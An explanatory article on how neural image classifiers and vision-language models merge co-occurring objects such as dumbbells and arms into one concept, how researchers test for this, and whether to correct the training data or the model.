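# When neural networks merge related objects into one concept, and whether to correct the data or the model

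## What it means for a network to merge two objects

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "dumbbell" or "hummingbird". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn their classes from labelled examples, not written definitions. If two objects almost always appear together in those examples, the network may form a merged concept (or concept fusion), which is an internal representation or class decision that responds to the two objects as if they were one. Such a network tends to miss an object when its usual companion is absent, and to report the object when only the companion is in view.

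### Google's dumbbells

The best-known case comes from *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), in which Google researchers used image classifiers to generate images of a chosen class. They started from random noise and gradually changed the pixels to raise the network's score for that class. This worked badly by itself, so they added a constraint that the image share some statistics of natural photographs, such as correlations between neighbouring pixels.

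Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, had already written a version of this down as an optimisation problem. If S(I) is the score that the network gives the chosen class for an image I, the task is to find the image that maximises

S(I) − λ‖I‖²

where ‖I‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values and λ sets how heavily to penalise extreme ones. Training a network uses the same machinery with the roles exchanged: training holds the images fixed and adjusts the network's weights, while visualisation holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image. Simonyan and colleagues maximised the raw score and not the probability that the network finally reports, because a class's probability also rises when the scores of other classes fall.

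For "dumbbell", the Google pictures did contain dumbbells, but with muscular arms attached. Mordvintsev and colleagues guessed at the reason: "Maybe it's never been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it." They did not report counting the armless dumbbells in the training images, or retraining the network with armless dumbbells added to see whether the arm went away. Later retellings presented the guess as fact. *Dream Formulations and Deep Neural Networks* (2018), an essay on machine-made images, says the network took the arm for an essential part because most dumbbell pictures online include one, which is also a weaker claim than "never".

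Looking at the training photographs is not hard. Much of this research uses ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)* (2022) reports, from inspecting its images, that almost all the pictures of tench, a freshwater fish, show people holding the fish.

Some years later, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, assembled real photographs that contain a class's usual companion but not the class object. The paper's supplement (2023) lists "dumbbell" among the 100 classes, with athletes as the companion. Each class has 75 photographs, chosen from images that at least two of four ImageNet classifiers had assigned to the class. So several later networks did label athletes without dumbbells as dumbbells, and the arm is more than an artefact of the drawing method. Because the photographs were selected for this error,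 they cannot be used to estimate how often it happens, and Google's guess about the cause remains untested.

### From pixels to a class score

The networks in *Inceptionism* had 10 to 30 layers of artificial neurons. Each neuron computes one number, its activation, from the numbers in the previous layer. Early layers respond to edges and corners, middle layers to shapes and parts such as a door or a leaf, and the last few to whole objects. A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes in one of its layers, often as a direction in the space of activations rather than as a single neuron. The representation is the full list of activations just before the output layer. In the ResNet-50 that Neuhaus and colleagues studied, this list has 2,048 entries.

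The output layer turns that list into scores by simple arithmetic. For each class it multiplies every activation φ by a weight w, adds up the products, and adds a constant b:

score = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + b

A toy network has two features, one for a bar with plates and one for a bent arm, each equal to 1 when present and 0 when absent. Its dumbbell score is 2 times the first feature plus 3 times the second, and it labels an image "dumbbell" when the score exceeds 2.5. A lifted dumbbell scores 5 and a bent arm with an empty hand scores 3, so the network labels both "dumbbell". A dumbbell lying on the floor scores only 2, so it does not get the label. A search for the image with the highest dumbbell score would return one that includes an arm.

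Such weights can arise because standard training measures only the network's answers, not how it reaches them. For each training example, a loss function gives a number that is larger the further the answer is from the label. Training adjusts the weights to make the average of these numbers as small as possible, which is called empirical risk minimisation. A right answer based on the arm therefore counts as much as one based on the dumbbell.

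A spurious correlation links a label to a cue that does not define it. The link holds in the training data but can fail in use. To see where it fails, researchers divide the data into groups. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) defines a group as a class paired with a value of the misleading cue. If arms are the misleading cue for dumbbells, the groups are dumbbells with arms, dumbbells without arms, other things with arms, and other things without arms. The usual teaching example is Waterbirds, a dataset of land and water birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. In its training set, the two groups in which bird and background match hold 3,498 and 1,057 images, and the two in which they clash hold 184 and 56 (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022, *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*). A classifier that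 used only the background would get 95% of the training images right, but every image in the two small groups wrong. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group the network handles worst, alongside overall accuracy.

Ye and colleagues' definition of a spurious correlation requires a cue that occurs with more than one class, but *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) objects that a perfect correlation can also be spurious. The objection matters for the dumbbell because, if Google's guess was literally true, the training set contained no dumbbells without arms, and an average over the training examples could not include errors on them.

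### Three conditions behind the same error

Suppose a network misses a dumbbell on the floor. At least three different conditions could produce the mistake.

(a) The representation has no separate feature for each object. A single direction in the activations represents dumbbell-with-arm, so no choice of output weights can separate the dumbbell from the arm. Kirichenko and colleagues cite earlier work on synthetic data in which networks failed to represent some of the predictive features. The ImageNet class "puck" may be an extreme case in natural images. One strong classifier labelled all 75 photographs of ice-hockey players without a puck as "puck", and the supplement to *Spurious Features Everywhere* concludes that the network never learned the object because the puck is tiny or invisible in the training pictures. This is an inference from the network's outputs, which could also come from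 a network with a weak puck feature and a large weight on players.

(b) Both features exist, but the output layer gives the companion too much weight. The toy network above is in this condition. Kirichenko and colleagues found strong signs of it in Waterbirds. They trained a network on a version in which background predicted bird type perfectly, and its worst-group accuracy on ordinary test images was 38.4%. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network reached 94%, about as good as one trained on balanced data, so it already had usable bird features. However, the network started from weights trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, so the features may have predated the biased data. The same team reports similar results on other datasets without such pretraining, except where the correlation was perfect and the true feature was much harder to learn than the misleading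 one.

(c) The network uses context sensibly and errs only in rare scenes. People also rely on context, especially when an object is blurred or half hidden. Suppose a smudged shape is equally likely to be a dumbbell or a rolling pin, and that a gripping hand appears in 90% of dumbbell photographs and 30% of rolling-pin photographs. Seeing a hand then makes a dumbbell three times as likely as a rolling pin. A classifier that uses the hand will make fewer mistakes overall than one that ignores it, though it will make some that the other would not. Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* that, because context reduces mistakes overall, one cannot simply strip it out of a network.

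Condition (a) is merging in the representation, and condition (b) is merging only in the class decision. Condition (c) is not merging, although it may produce the same error rates. The boundary of (c) is hard to draw. Neuhaus and colleagues draw it where the companion alone is enough to trigger the class, and they call such a cue harmful. ImageNet classifiers plainly cross that line when they label photographs of bees on a hummingbird feeder as "hummingbird", with the bee in full view. *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk* (2018) found that for small or difficult objects, such as a computer mouse, classifiers usually scored images of the context without the object higher than images of the object without its context. That is hard to defend as a sensible use of evidence. The classifier's purpose also matters. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that if the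 task were to sort birds by habitat, the background would be the relevant cue and the bird's own features would be spurious.

Separating the three conditions takes more than accuracy figures. It takes images with one object removed, and measurements on the activations themselves.

None of them is the same as a polysemantic neuron, which is a neuron that responds to unrelated things. Suppose two neurons have activations of (1, 1) for a cat and (1, 0) for a car. The first neuron fires for both, so someone who looked at it alone might conclude that the network confuses cats with cars. But the output layer can subtract the second activation from the first, which gives 0 for the cat and 1 for the car, so the network can still tell them apart. A polysemantic neuron can also respond to objects that never appeared in the same photograph, whereas merging of the dumbbell kind involves objects that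 appear together.

For the same reason, findings about single neurons do little to distinguish (a) from (b). *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2025) found that in convolutional networks, the older standard design for vision, some neurons encode only the spurious feature and others encode both the spurious and the true feature. A network with such mixed neurons can still separate the two features in its representation as a whole.

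### One problem under several names

The research literature has no single name for this. Singh and colleagues use the terms contextual bias and co-occurring bias, and give the example of a classifier that may fail to recognise a microwave outdoors, or report a refrigerator in a kitchen that has only a microwave. Others study shortcut learning. The Gradient's *Shortcuts* defines a shortcut as a solution that does well on a typical test set but fails under different circumstances. A third community prefers the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to answer questions but was reading its questioners' faces. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, call the field "terminologically fractured" and complain that researchers mostly cite work from their own community. Most of these terms are broader than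 merging, because they also cover hospital markings on X-rays and photographers' tags, where the misleading cue is not an object in the scene. None of them by itself distinguishes (a) from (b).

### Whether the examples or the learning procedure is at fault

One view is that the network learned what it was shown, so the remedy is to change the training data. Google's guess fits this view, as does a remark by Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025) recounts the episode, in which LeCun argued publicly with the AI researcher Timnit Gebru in 2020 over a program that sharpened blurred faces and made everyone look white. LeCun blamed the mostly white photographs in the training set. More recently, researchers at North Carolina State University (2025) supported this view by tracing learned spurious correlations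 to a very small subset of the training data.

The opposing view is that the examples held enough information and the learning procedure failed to use it. An article in The Conversation made an early version of this argument soon after the dumbbell pictures appeared. It compared the network's error to believing that cherries occur only on top of ice cream sundaes, and took the error as a sign that such systems lack something that biological information processing has. Kirichenko and colleagues supply much better evidence, since their networks had learned to represent the birds and then underused what they had learned. The researcher Sara Hooker adds a practical argument, reported in *Bias in the Machine?*. She argues that fixing the data requires people to know in advance which attribute causes the harm and to have complete, reliable labels for it, and that they rarely have either.

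The choice between correcting the data and correcting the model depends largely on whether the training set contains any examples that separate the two objects. Ordinary Waterbirds has 240 images that contradict the background rule, so a training procedure that made better use of them could improve the results without new photographs. If the training set has no armless dumbbells, the labels alone don't favour "dumbbell" over "dumbbell with arm", and any preference has to come from elsewhere, such as earlier training or the design of the network. The two camps are also less opposed than they sound. *Shortcuts* observes that the data, the architecture, the objective and the optimiser (the rule that updates the weights) jointly constrain what a network learns, and often leave several solutions open. New examples can rule out a bad solution, and a new procedure can change which of the remaining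 solutions the network settles on, so either may work whatever the original cause was.

A data change is a correction that alters which examples the network trains on or how much each one counts. Examples include adding photographs of dumbbells on the floor and adding counterfactual images, in which an editor removes the arm and keeps everything else the same. A model change alters the architecture, the trained weights, the activations, or the training objective, except that giving examples fixed weights in the objective counts as a data change.

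Two kinds of reweighting are hard to classify as data changes or model changes. The first multiplies the loss on chosen examples by a fixed number. This changes the formula for the average loss, but it counts as a data change because giving an example a weight of three has the same effect on that average as putting three copies of it in the training set. The second kind sets the weights according to the network's own errors during training, as in methods that always concentrate on the group with the highest current loss. It counts as a model change because it is no longer equivalent to copying examples.

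Retraining the output layer on balanced data is harder to classify. Kirichenko and colleagues take a network that has had standard training, freeze its features, and refit only the output layer on a small dataset in which all groups are equally common. Delzer and Bender classify this as modifying the dataset because it works by selecting a balanced sample. But it also replaces trained weights while keeping most of the network unchanged, which makes it a model change by the definition above. It is best treated as a hybrid, since counting it as only a data change or only a model change could alter the result of a comparison between the two.

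What retraining the last layer can repair depends on whether the network has separate features for the two objects. The toy network does, so new weights of 3 for the bar and plates and 0 for the arm correct both errors. If a network has only a joint feature for the pair, new weights can't separate the objects. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested the method on realistic medical data and found that it can raise worst-group accuracy but still leave the classifier susceptible to the spurious cue.

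## How to test whether two objects have been merged

A network that fails to recognize a dumbbell on the floor may lack a separate dumbbell feature (condition (a) above), may have one but give too much weight to the presence of an arm (b), or may use context sensibly and fail only on hard photographs (c). Generating an image that strongly activates the class doesn't rule out any of these explanations. Showing the network each object alone can make (c) implausible, but separating (a) from (b) requires access to the network's activations.

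### Drawing an image that excites the class

The test behind Google's dumbbell picture needs only a trained network and the name of a class, and it produces an image for a person to inspect. Because the search adds whatever raises the score, an arm in the picture is good evidence that arms raise the dumbbell score. But this would happen under all three conditions. The toy network's highest-scoring image contains both objects, even though the network has a separate feature for each. A network with a single joint feature would produce the same image, and so would one that uses context sensibly, since an arm is evidence for a dumbbell. The picture also doesn't show whether an arm alone would be enough for the network to report a dumbbell.

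Neuhaus and colleagues got more out of the method by splitting the class score into parts and drawing one part at a time. They took the products of activation and weight that the output layer adds up for an image x, and ran a principal component analysis on them across the class's training images, which finds the directions in which the products vary most. This let them write the score as

score(x) = α₁(x) + α₂(x) + … + constant

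where each α is the contribution of one direction. If some of the training photographs differ from the rest in a consistent way, the difference tends to get a direction of its own. For "hummingbird", one direction turned out to stand for the bird feeder. A feeder was visible in 15% of the training photographs, and part of one in another 15%.

The team started with a plain grey image and adjusted it to maximise a single α instead of the whole score. For the feeder direction, this produced a feeder with no bird, which the network still classified as a hummingbird. This is a stronger result than a dumbbell with an arm attached, because the companion object appears by itself. However, the method requires an adversarially robust network, one trained to withstand tiny, deliberately misleading changes to the pixels. In an ordinary network, the same search produces meaningless noise. Generated images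 are also unusual inputs, so a network may respond to them differently than to photographs.

### Showing each object alone

A behavioural test uses four kinds of photographs: the object with its companion, the object alone, the companion alone, and neither. The tester measures how often the network detects the object in each kind. If it detects the object less often when the companion is missing, it relies on the companion. If it falsely detects the object more often in photographs of the companion alone than in photographs with neither, the companion helps to trigger the class. Without the photographs with neither as a baseline, a network that detected the object everywhere would appear to have merged the two. Some measures use only part of this design. For example, Singh and colleagues' bias ratio compares a network's average score for an object with and without its companion.

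Neuhaus and colleagues carried out the companion-alone part for ImageNet. To find candidate companions, they made drawings for the top 128 directions of each class and kept the ten that the network most confidently assigned to the class. A researcher then looked at each drawing, the five training photographs that scored highest on the same direction, and heat maps of the image regions responsible. If all of these showed something other than the class object, the researcher marked the direction as spurious. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all 1,000. A second person then checked the marked directions, leaving 322 in 230 classes.

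The team then tested whether real photographs had the same effect. They ranked the 9 million photographs of OpenImages, a public collection, by their α for a given companion. From the top 625 that the robust network had assigned to the class, they kept those that three ordinary classifiers also assigned to it and that did not show the class object. For the classes they illustrated in detail, this left between 77 photographs (hummingbird) and 179 (freight car, where the companion is graffiti). These are 12% and 29% of the photographs examined, but they are not error rates, because the ranking favoured photographs likely to fool the network and the rejected ones included photographs of real hummingbirds. OpenImages has few pictures of hummingbird feeders, so many of the 77 showed red flowers, and the team collected more pictures of feeders from Flickr.

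A similar search produced Spurious ImageNet, the dataset of companion-only photographs for 100 classes described earlier. The team had picked those photographs for fooling classifiers, so they used a pairwise comparison instead of a raw error rate. Over all pairs of a genuine photograph of the class and a companion-only photograph, they measured how often a classifier gives the class a higher probability for the genuine one. A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that cannot tell the two apart scores 0.5. At 0.9, the companion-only photograph still ranks higher in one pair out of ten. The robust network averaged 0.630, and ordinary classifiers trained on ImageNet alone scored between 0.803 and 0.882. Classifiers first trained on a larger version of ImageNet, which has separate classes for some of the companions, such as bird feeders, scored between 0.893 and 0.921.

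All of these were image classifiers from 2023 or earlier. In *DASH*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), who are part of the same group, extended the search to models that answer questions about images. They covered 380 objects and a collection of about 5 billion web images, asked the models "Can you see a [name of object] in this image?", and used an object detector to discard images that did contain the object. For three models, they found more than 950,000 images that drew a false "yes". When people checked a sample for one of the models, 5.2% of the images did contain the object and another 7.8% were ambiguous. Some of the links were between objects that people don't photograph together. One model reported leopards in pictures of beads, perhaps because "leopard beads" exist as a product, so this sort of association may come from words rather than from objects appearing together in images.

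A behavioural test can count against (c) if the photographs are clear, because blur cannot explain why a network reports a hummingbird when only a feeder is in plain view. But no behavioural test of this kind can tell (a) from (b). Suppose that an earlier layer of a second toy network adds 2 for a bar with plates and 3 for an arm, and passes only the total to the output layer. The four kinds of image score 5, 2, 3 and 0, exactly as in the original toy network. The dumbbell images have totals of 5 and 2, and the others have 3 and 0. No cut-off separates the two groups, so new output weights cannot repair the second network.

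### Reading the representation

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a network's activations as its input. To test for merging, a researcher collects equal numbers of all four kinds of photograph, records the network's representation of each, and trains the probe to detect whether a dumbbell is present, keeping the network's own weights fixed. The researcher then tests the probe on new photographs. A probe that gives weight 1 to the bar and plates and 0 to the arm makes no mistakes on the original toy network, but every linear probe fails on the second toy network.

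A successful probe therefore rules out (a) for the layer it reads, but it does not show that the network uses the information. The original toy network, for example, misses every dumbbell on the floor, while a probe on its activations finds them all. Failure is harder to interpret, because the probe may have had too few examples, or the network may encode the object in a form that a weighted sum cannot recover. If nearly all the dumbbells in the probe's training photographs come with arms, the probe may learn to rely on arms for the same reason the network did.

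To find out what a network uses, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the answer changes. For example, Neuhaus and colleagues removed the positive contributions of their 322 directions from the class scores. The robust network's average on Spurious ImageNet rose from 0.630 to 0.763, while its accuracy on the normal ImageNet test fell only from 57.4% to 56.8%. If the feeder and the bird had shared one direction, removing it should also have made the network worse at recognizing hummingbirds. This suggests condition (b) for many of these classes, although an average over 1,000 classes could hide some in condition (a).

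These methods still need a person to recognise the companion. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, tried to automate that step for vision transformers, the design behind most recent vision systems. They trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate part of the computation in each layer of the transformer. The transcoder must do this with a dictionary of 6,144 features, of which only about 35 may be active at once, and this restriction pushes each feature towards a single recognisable concept. Each feature reads from one layer and writes to that layer and later ones. The strength of the link from an earlier feature s to a later feature t is

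link(s → t) = P(s and t both active) × ⟨d_s, e_t⟩

where d_s is the sum of what s writes into the layers up to t, e_t is the pattern that t responds to, and the angle brackets denote the dot product, which is large when the two match. The second factor comes straight from the transcoder's weights. The first is there because many pairs of features match on paper but are rarely active together.

To test whether strong links matter, Chen and colleagues replaced the ten features most strongly linked to a class with their average values. Across 50 ImageNet classes, the accuracy of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, fell from 60% to 22%. Replacing randomly chosen features did not lower it. The team then treated features as spurious if they were strongly linked to a class but seldom active in photographs of it. In a transformer trained on ImageNet, this method identified graffiti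 as spurious for "freight car" and the bird feeder for "hummingbird", in agreement with Neuhaus and colleagues.

Two examples with known answers are too few to show how often the method raises false alarms or misses a companion. The method also treats strongly linked, often active features as causal rather than spurious, so it would miss an arm that appears in nearly every dumbbell photograph unless the photographs used for the check include enough dumbbells without one. Like sparse autoencoders, a related tool, the transcoder is an imperfect imitation, and it captures the transformer's attention steps only indirectly. *SPELUNKA* (2026) similarly aims to find and name associations in vision-language models without choosing a classification task beforehand.

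Chen and colleagues also used the links to intervene. They trained a linear probe on CLIP to sort the birds in Waterbirds, and it classified only 48% of waterbirds on land correctly. They then identified features that mattered on only one background, land or water, assumed that these encode the background, and replaced them with their averages. Accuracy on waterbirds on land rose to 71%, while accuracy on landbirds on land fell from 98% to 95%. Replacing random features instead lowered accuracy on waterbirds on land to 22%. This suggests that the representation contained usable information about the birds and that the probe had given the background too much weight, as in (b). But the comparison covers only birds on land, so part of the gain could come from a general shift towards answering "waterbird".

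### Current multimodal models

Many vision systems now combine an image encoder with a language model and answer questions in words. They have no fixed list of classes, but the four kinds of photograph work just as well with a yes-or-no question. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) automates a version of this test. GPT-4 lists up to 32 things that often appear with an object, and an object detector ranks photographs by how clearly they show each one. The model under test then answers three phrasings of the same question about the 50 or 100 photographs at each end of the ranking.

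One of the questions was "Is there a fire hydrant in the image?" When there was one, Meta's Llama 3.2 correctly answered yes 96% of the time in street scenes and 83% of the time in unusual places, such as a warehouse. The model reported a nonexistent hydrant seven times as often in street scenes as in random images. A poster by Hosseini and colleagues gives similar examples from GPT-4o, which failed to identify a bus in a traffic jam where no kerb was visible.

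The table shows how often five models reported an object in photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. All figures are percentages, averaged over object types.

| Model | Object with companion | Object alone | Companion alone | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3 | 80.1 | 13.5 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9 | 86.4 | 6.8 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 | 95.0 | 80.0 | 18.1 | 3.8 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 95.6 | 79.6 | 21.8 | 2.7 |
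| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0 | 67.6 | 11.2 | 1.4 |

For each model and object, Hosseini and colleagues chose the companion with the largest effect, so the figures describe bad cases rather than typical ones. They also don't give a reliable ranking of the models, because Qwen3.5, released in February 2026, made the fewest false reports here but the most on a set of ImageNet classes, where its rate was 18.8% with the companion and 1.9% without it. An object without its usual companion may also be smaller or partly hidden in these photographs, which would account for some of the misses under (c).

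Editing the same photograph would avoid that problem, but damaging the image causes errors of its own. When the team deleted the part of the input that contained the object, Qwen2-VL's false reports on COCO rose to 35.3% when the companion was present and 15.1% when it was absent, compared with 1.8% in natural photographs without the companion. Prompting did not help much. Telling Qwen2-VL which companion was the most misleading cut its false reports from 9.5% to 4.8%, but the model also recognised fewer of the objects that appeared alone (88.9%, down from 91.9%).

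*Escaping the SpuriVerse*, a benchmark that Yang, Lee and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2025, starts from a model's mistakes instead of a list of objects. The team took 11,225 multiple-choice questions about images that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o attributed 1,717 of the errors to a spurious cue, and human reviewers agreed in 194 cases. For each of these, the team generated ten images with the cue and ten without it. They kept the 124 cases where the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points or more. About a third of the 124 involve objects that often occur together, such as ski poles that lead a model to answer that a walking person is skiing. The rest involve other cues, such as the background or a visually dominant figure, so the overall scores don't measure merging alone.

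None of the 15 models they tested got more than 35.0% of the original 124 questions right, while random guessing would get 40.7%. The scores are below chance largely because the team selected questions with a tempting wrong answer. The generated images with the cue are a fairer test, though the team filtered those too. On these, OpenAI's o4-mini did best with 50.5%, compared with 83.7% on ordinary questions from the same sources.

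Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned two models on generated images for some of the cues and tested them on cues left out of training. Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved from 35.2% to 78.4% on the original photographs, but fell from 81.2% to 67.2% on ordinary questions. When ordinary questions were added to the training set, it scored 64.8% on the photographs and 74.5% on ordinary questions. The team concludes that models can learn a general skill of ignoring shortcuts, and that they normally depend on shortcuts for some of their accuracy. But a model that had learned to avoid the most obvious answer would show the same two changes. Augustin and colleagues got a smaller gain and a smaller loss when they fine-tuned PaliGemma on images in which it had reported an absent object, together with twice as many that did contain the object. Its accuracy on their own benchmark rose from 56.4% to 68.0%, and its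 average on two general question-answering tests fell by 0.9 percentage points.

Newer models still make these errors. Li, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *ORIC*, asked GPT-5 about objects that fit the scene and then, on the same images, about objects that were present but out of place or absent but expected. On a measure that combines misses and false reports, GPT-5 scored 100 on the first 50 questions and about 61 on the other 50. In a larger test with 2,000 questions, it found 71% of the out-of-place objects and correctly said that 89% of the expected objects were absent. The test is partly tailored to GPT-5, because Li and colleagues used that model to choose the objects that seemed unlikely given the rest of the scene. Poor visibility cannot fully explain the misses, because even among large objects GPT-5 found 84%, compared with 94% on a standard benchmark.

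*When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) reports that models do well on present objects and on randomly chosen absent ones, but worse on absent objects that often co-occur with what is in the picture. Consistent with this, *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that the older LLaVA-1.6 reported an absent object in 56% to 65% of images that kept its usual context. The evidence for Gemini 3 is thinner. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a single case in which Gemini 3 Flash correctly denied an object that the scene implied, while another model reported it. None of these studies includes the strongest models of late 2026.

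Larger models are not reliably better. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 CLIP-type models on UrbanCars, a set of composite images in which both the background and a companion object, such as a traffic light or a cow, can mislead the model about the type of car. Parameter count had almost no correlation with worst-group accuracy (0.05) but a strong one with ImageNet accuracy (0.68). Three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83% and 85% had worst-group accuracies of 31%, 74% and 86%. Training set size correlated more strongly with worst-group accuracy (0.41) than parameter count did.

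All of these results are behavioural, so they don't show whether current models are in condition (a) or (b). Hosseini and colleagues trained linear probes on image-encoder features and found that the probes also recognised objects less often without their companions, by about 6 percentage points on average. They conclude that the bias already exists in the encoder. The gap persisted when they varied the probes' training images, but its size changed, so some of it may come from those images. There is also evidence for (b). *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) shows that models often report an essential part of an object after an editor has removed that part from the photograph. It cites an estimate that, in two models with public weights, most errors arose where the model had encoded the visual evidence but did not use it in its answer. If the same holds for missing companions, (b) is the more common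 condition in such models, and they already encode much of the information needed for a correct answer.

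## How correlations in the training data produce merged concepts

Imagine a training set of 1,000 gym photographs. Half show dumbbells and half show other equipment:

| | Arm in view | No arm in view |
|---|---|---|
| Dumbbell | 490 | 10 |
| Other equipment | 10 | 490 |

A network that answered "dumbbell" whenever it found an arm, and ignored the equipment, would get 980 of the 1,000 photographs right, or 98%. It would get 50% on a balanced test with equal numbers from all four groups, and 0% on the 20 exceptions. A network that recognised the dumbbell itself would get 100% on all three. Standard training uses only the original 1,000 photographs, where the two networks differ by 2 percentage points. The gap would be just as small on a test set from the same gym. Delzer and Bender use this 98-to-2 split in experiments described in a later section.

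### When the two objects never appear apart

Without the 20 exceptions, the training set cannot distinguish these two networks at all. At least four rules fit it perfectly:

| Answer "dumbbell" if the photograph shows | Dumbbell with arm | Dumbbell alone | Arm with other equipment | Other equipment alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a dumbbell | yes | yes | no | no |
| an arm | yes | no | yes | no |
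| both | yes | no | no | no |
| either | yes | yes | yes | no |

Only the first and last kinds of photograph remain in the training set, and the four rules give the same answers on both. Any objective that depends only on the network's answers to these photographs therefore has the same value for all four rules. This applies to the average loss, a loss that gives some photographs extra weight, and the loss on the worst group, because the groups that would distinguish the rules are empty. Adding more photographs of the same two kinds doesn't help. Statisticians call this an identifiability problem because the data don't determine which rule is right.

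Exceptions to a correlation differ in which concepts they rule out. Photographs of arms with other equipment rule out "an arm" and "either", but not "a dumbbell" or "both". Only a photograph of a dumbbell without an arm can rule out "both". ImageNet has plenty of arms in other classes, such as those of the people holding tench, so if Google's guess was literally true, its network's training data ruled out "an arm" and "either" but not "both".

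Images of arms in other classes also do less to help a network separate arms from dumbbells when it has to choose among 1,000 classes. From a photograph of someone holding a fish, the network learns to give the fish more weight than the arm. It doesn't learn how to label an arm with an empty hand, so "dumbbell" can still score highest when nothing in the image supports another class. This may be why classifiers labelled athletes without dumbbells as dumbbells.

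The identifiability argument covers only what the network can learn from these photographs and their labels. A network that has already trained on other pictures may have separate features for arms and dumbbells before it trains on the gym photographs. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) describes such pretraining as information the network already has, so it needs less new information to learn a complicated but correct rule. A penalty on large weights can also favour one rule over another that fits the labels equally well, because the penalty depends on the weights and not only on the network's answers. The architecture and the order in which training finds the features can also favour one rule. But these built-in preferences favour whichever rule is easiest for the network, which may be to detect the arm.

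### Why a few exceptions are often not enough

With the 20 exceptions back in the training set, only the rule "a dumbbell" classifies every photograph correctly. Standard training may still produce something close to "an arm", partly because of simplicity bias, its tendency to find simple rules.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) found in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that this bias can be extreme. They made joined pictures by placing a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car, or a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck. Either half was nearly enough to identify the class, and a network given only the photographs classified 95.4% of them correctly. But when they trained four standard architectures on the joined pictures, all four relied entirely on the digits. Replacing the photographs with randomly chosen ones left the networks' scores essentially unchanged.

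In another experiment, the simple cue was less reliable than the complicated ones. A single cut along one coordinate classified 95% of the points correctly, while a pattern of seven alternating bands along any of the other coordinates classified all of them correctly. The networks used the single cut and scored about 95% on new data. When Shah and colleagues removed that coordinate, the networks learned the bands and scored 100%. The bias toward simple cues therefore reduced accuracy even on ordinary test data.

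An arm is not simpler than a dumbbell in any such obvious way, and Shah and colleagues only hypothesise that misleading cues in real photographs tend to be simple. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) gives a more general account, which distinguishes how well a cue predicts the label (predictivity) from how easily a network can extract it (availability). In the gym, the arm has a predictivity of 98% and the dumbbell 100%, but the arm may be more available.

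One of their experiments used images of a circle and a square, where the colour of each shape imperfectly predicted the class. When each colour predicted the class correctly 90% of the time, a ResNet-18 relied on the larger shape more than a statistically optimal classifier would. It could still do so when the larger shape was less reliable than the smaller one.

Hermann and colleagues then trained networks on images from Waterbirds in which the bird predicted the label 99% of the time. As they made the background more predictive, accuracy on images where the bird and background clashed fell much further than it would have for an optimal classifier. Accuracy on these images rose when the team enlarged the birds, blanked out patches of the background or removed its colour. These changes made the background harder to use without changing how well it predicted the label, which is good evidence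 that availability matters separately from predictiveness. An arm would have the same kind of advantage over the dumbbell in its hand, because it often fills more of the photograph. Availability and predictiveness can be hard to separate in practice, though. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that the measured availability of a shortcut rises with its correlation with the label.

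A small calculation shows how much availability can matter. Suppose a network's score is a weighted sum of an arm feature and a dumbbell feature, each positive when the object is present and negative when it is absent. Suppose also that the arm feature is 5 times as large. At the start of training, every photograph pulls equally hard on the weights. All 1,000 photographs pull the dumbbell weight in the right direction, while 980 pull the arm weight one way and 20 pull it the other, for a net pull of 960. The size of the arm feature counts twice, because it makes the weight grow 5 times as fast and makes each unit of weight add 5 times as much to the score. The arm's contribution therefore grows 960 × 25 ÷ 1,000 = 24 times as fast as the dumbbell's.

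*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves a related result for a simplified model of very wide networks. Early in training, the network learns the spurious feature faster than the true one if

βₛ(2α − 1) > β꜀

where βₛ and β꜀ are the strengths of the spurious and true features, and α is the share of examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. In the gym, α is 0.98 and the left side is 0.96βₛ, so an arm feature only 5% stronger than the dumbbell feature would take the lead.

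### How the easy cue slows the learning of the other

Once a network relies on the arm, the photographs that it can classify correctly from the arm alone no longer change its weights much. With the usual loss for yes-or-no questions, each photograph pulls on the weights in proportion to one minus the probability that the network gives to the right answer. That probability starts at 0.5 for every photograph, so the total pull towards the dumbbell feature is 500. A network that used only the arm would settle at a probability of 0.98 for the answer that the arm predicts. Each of the 980 ordinary photographs would then have a pull of 0.02, and each of the 20 exceptions a pull of 0.98. The total pull towards the dumbbell feature would be about 39, half of it from the exceptions.

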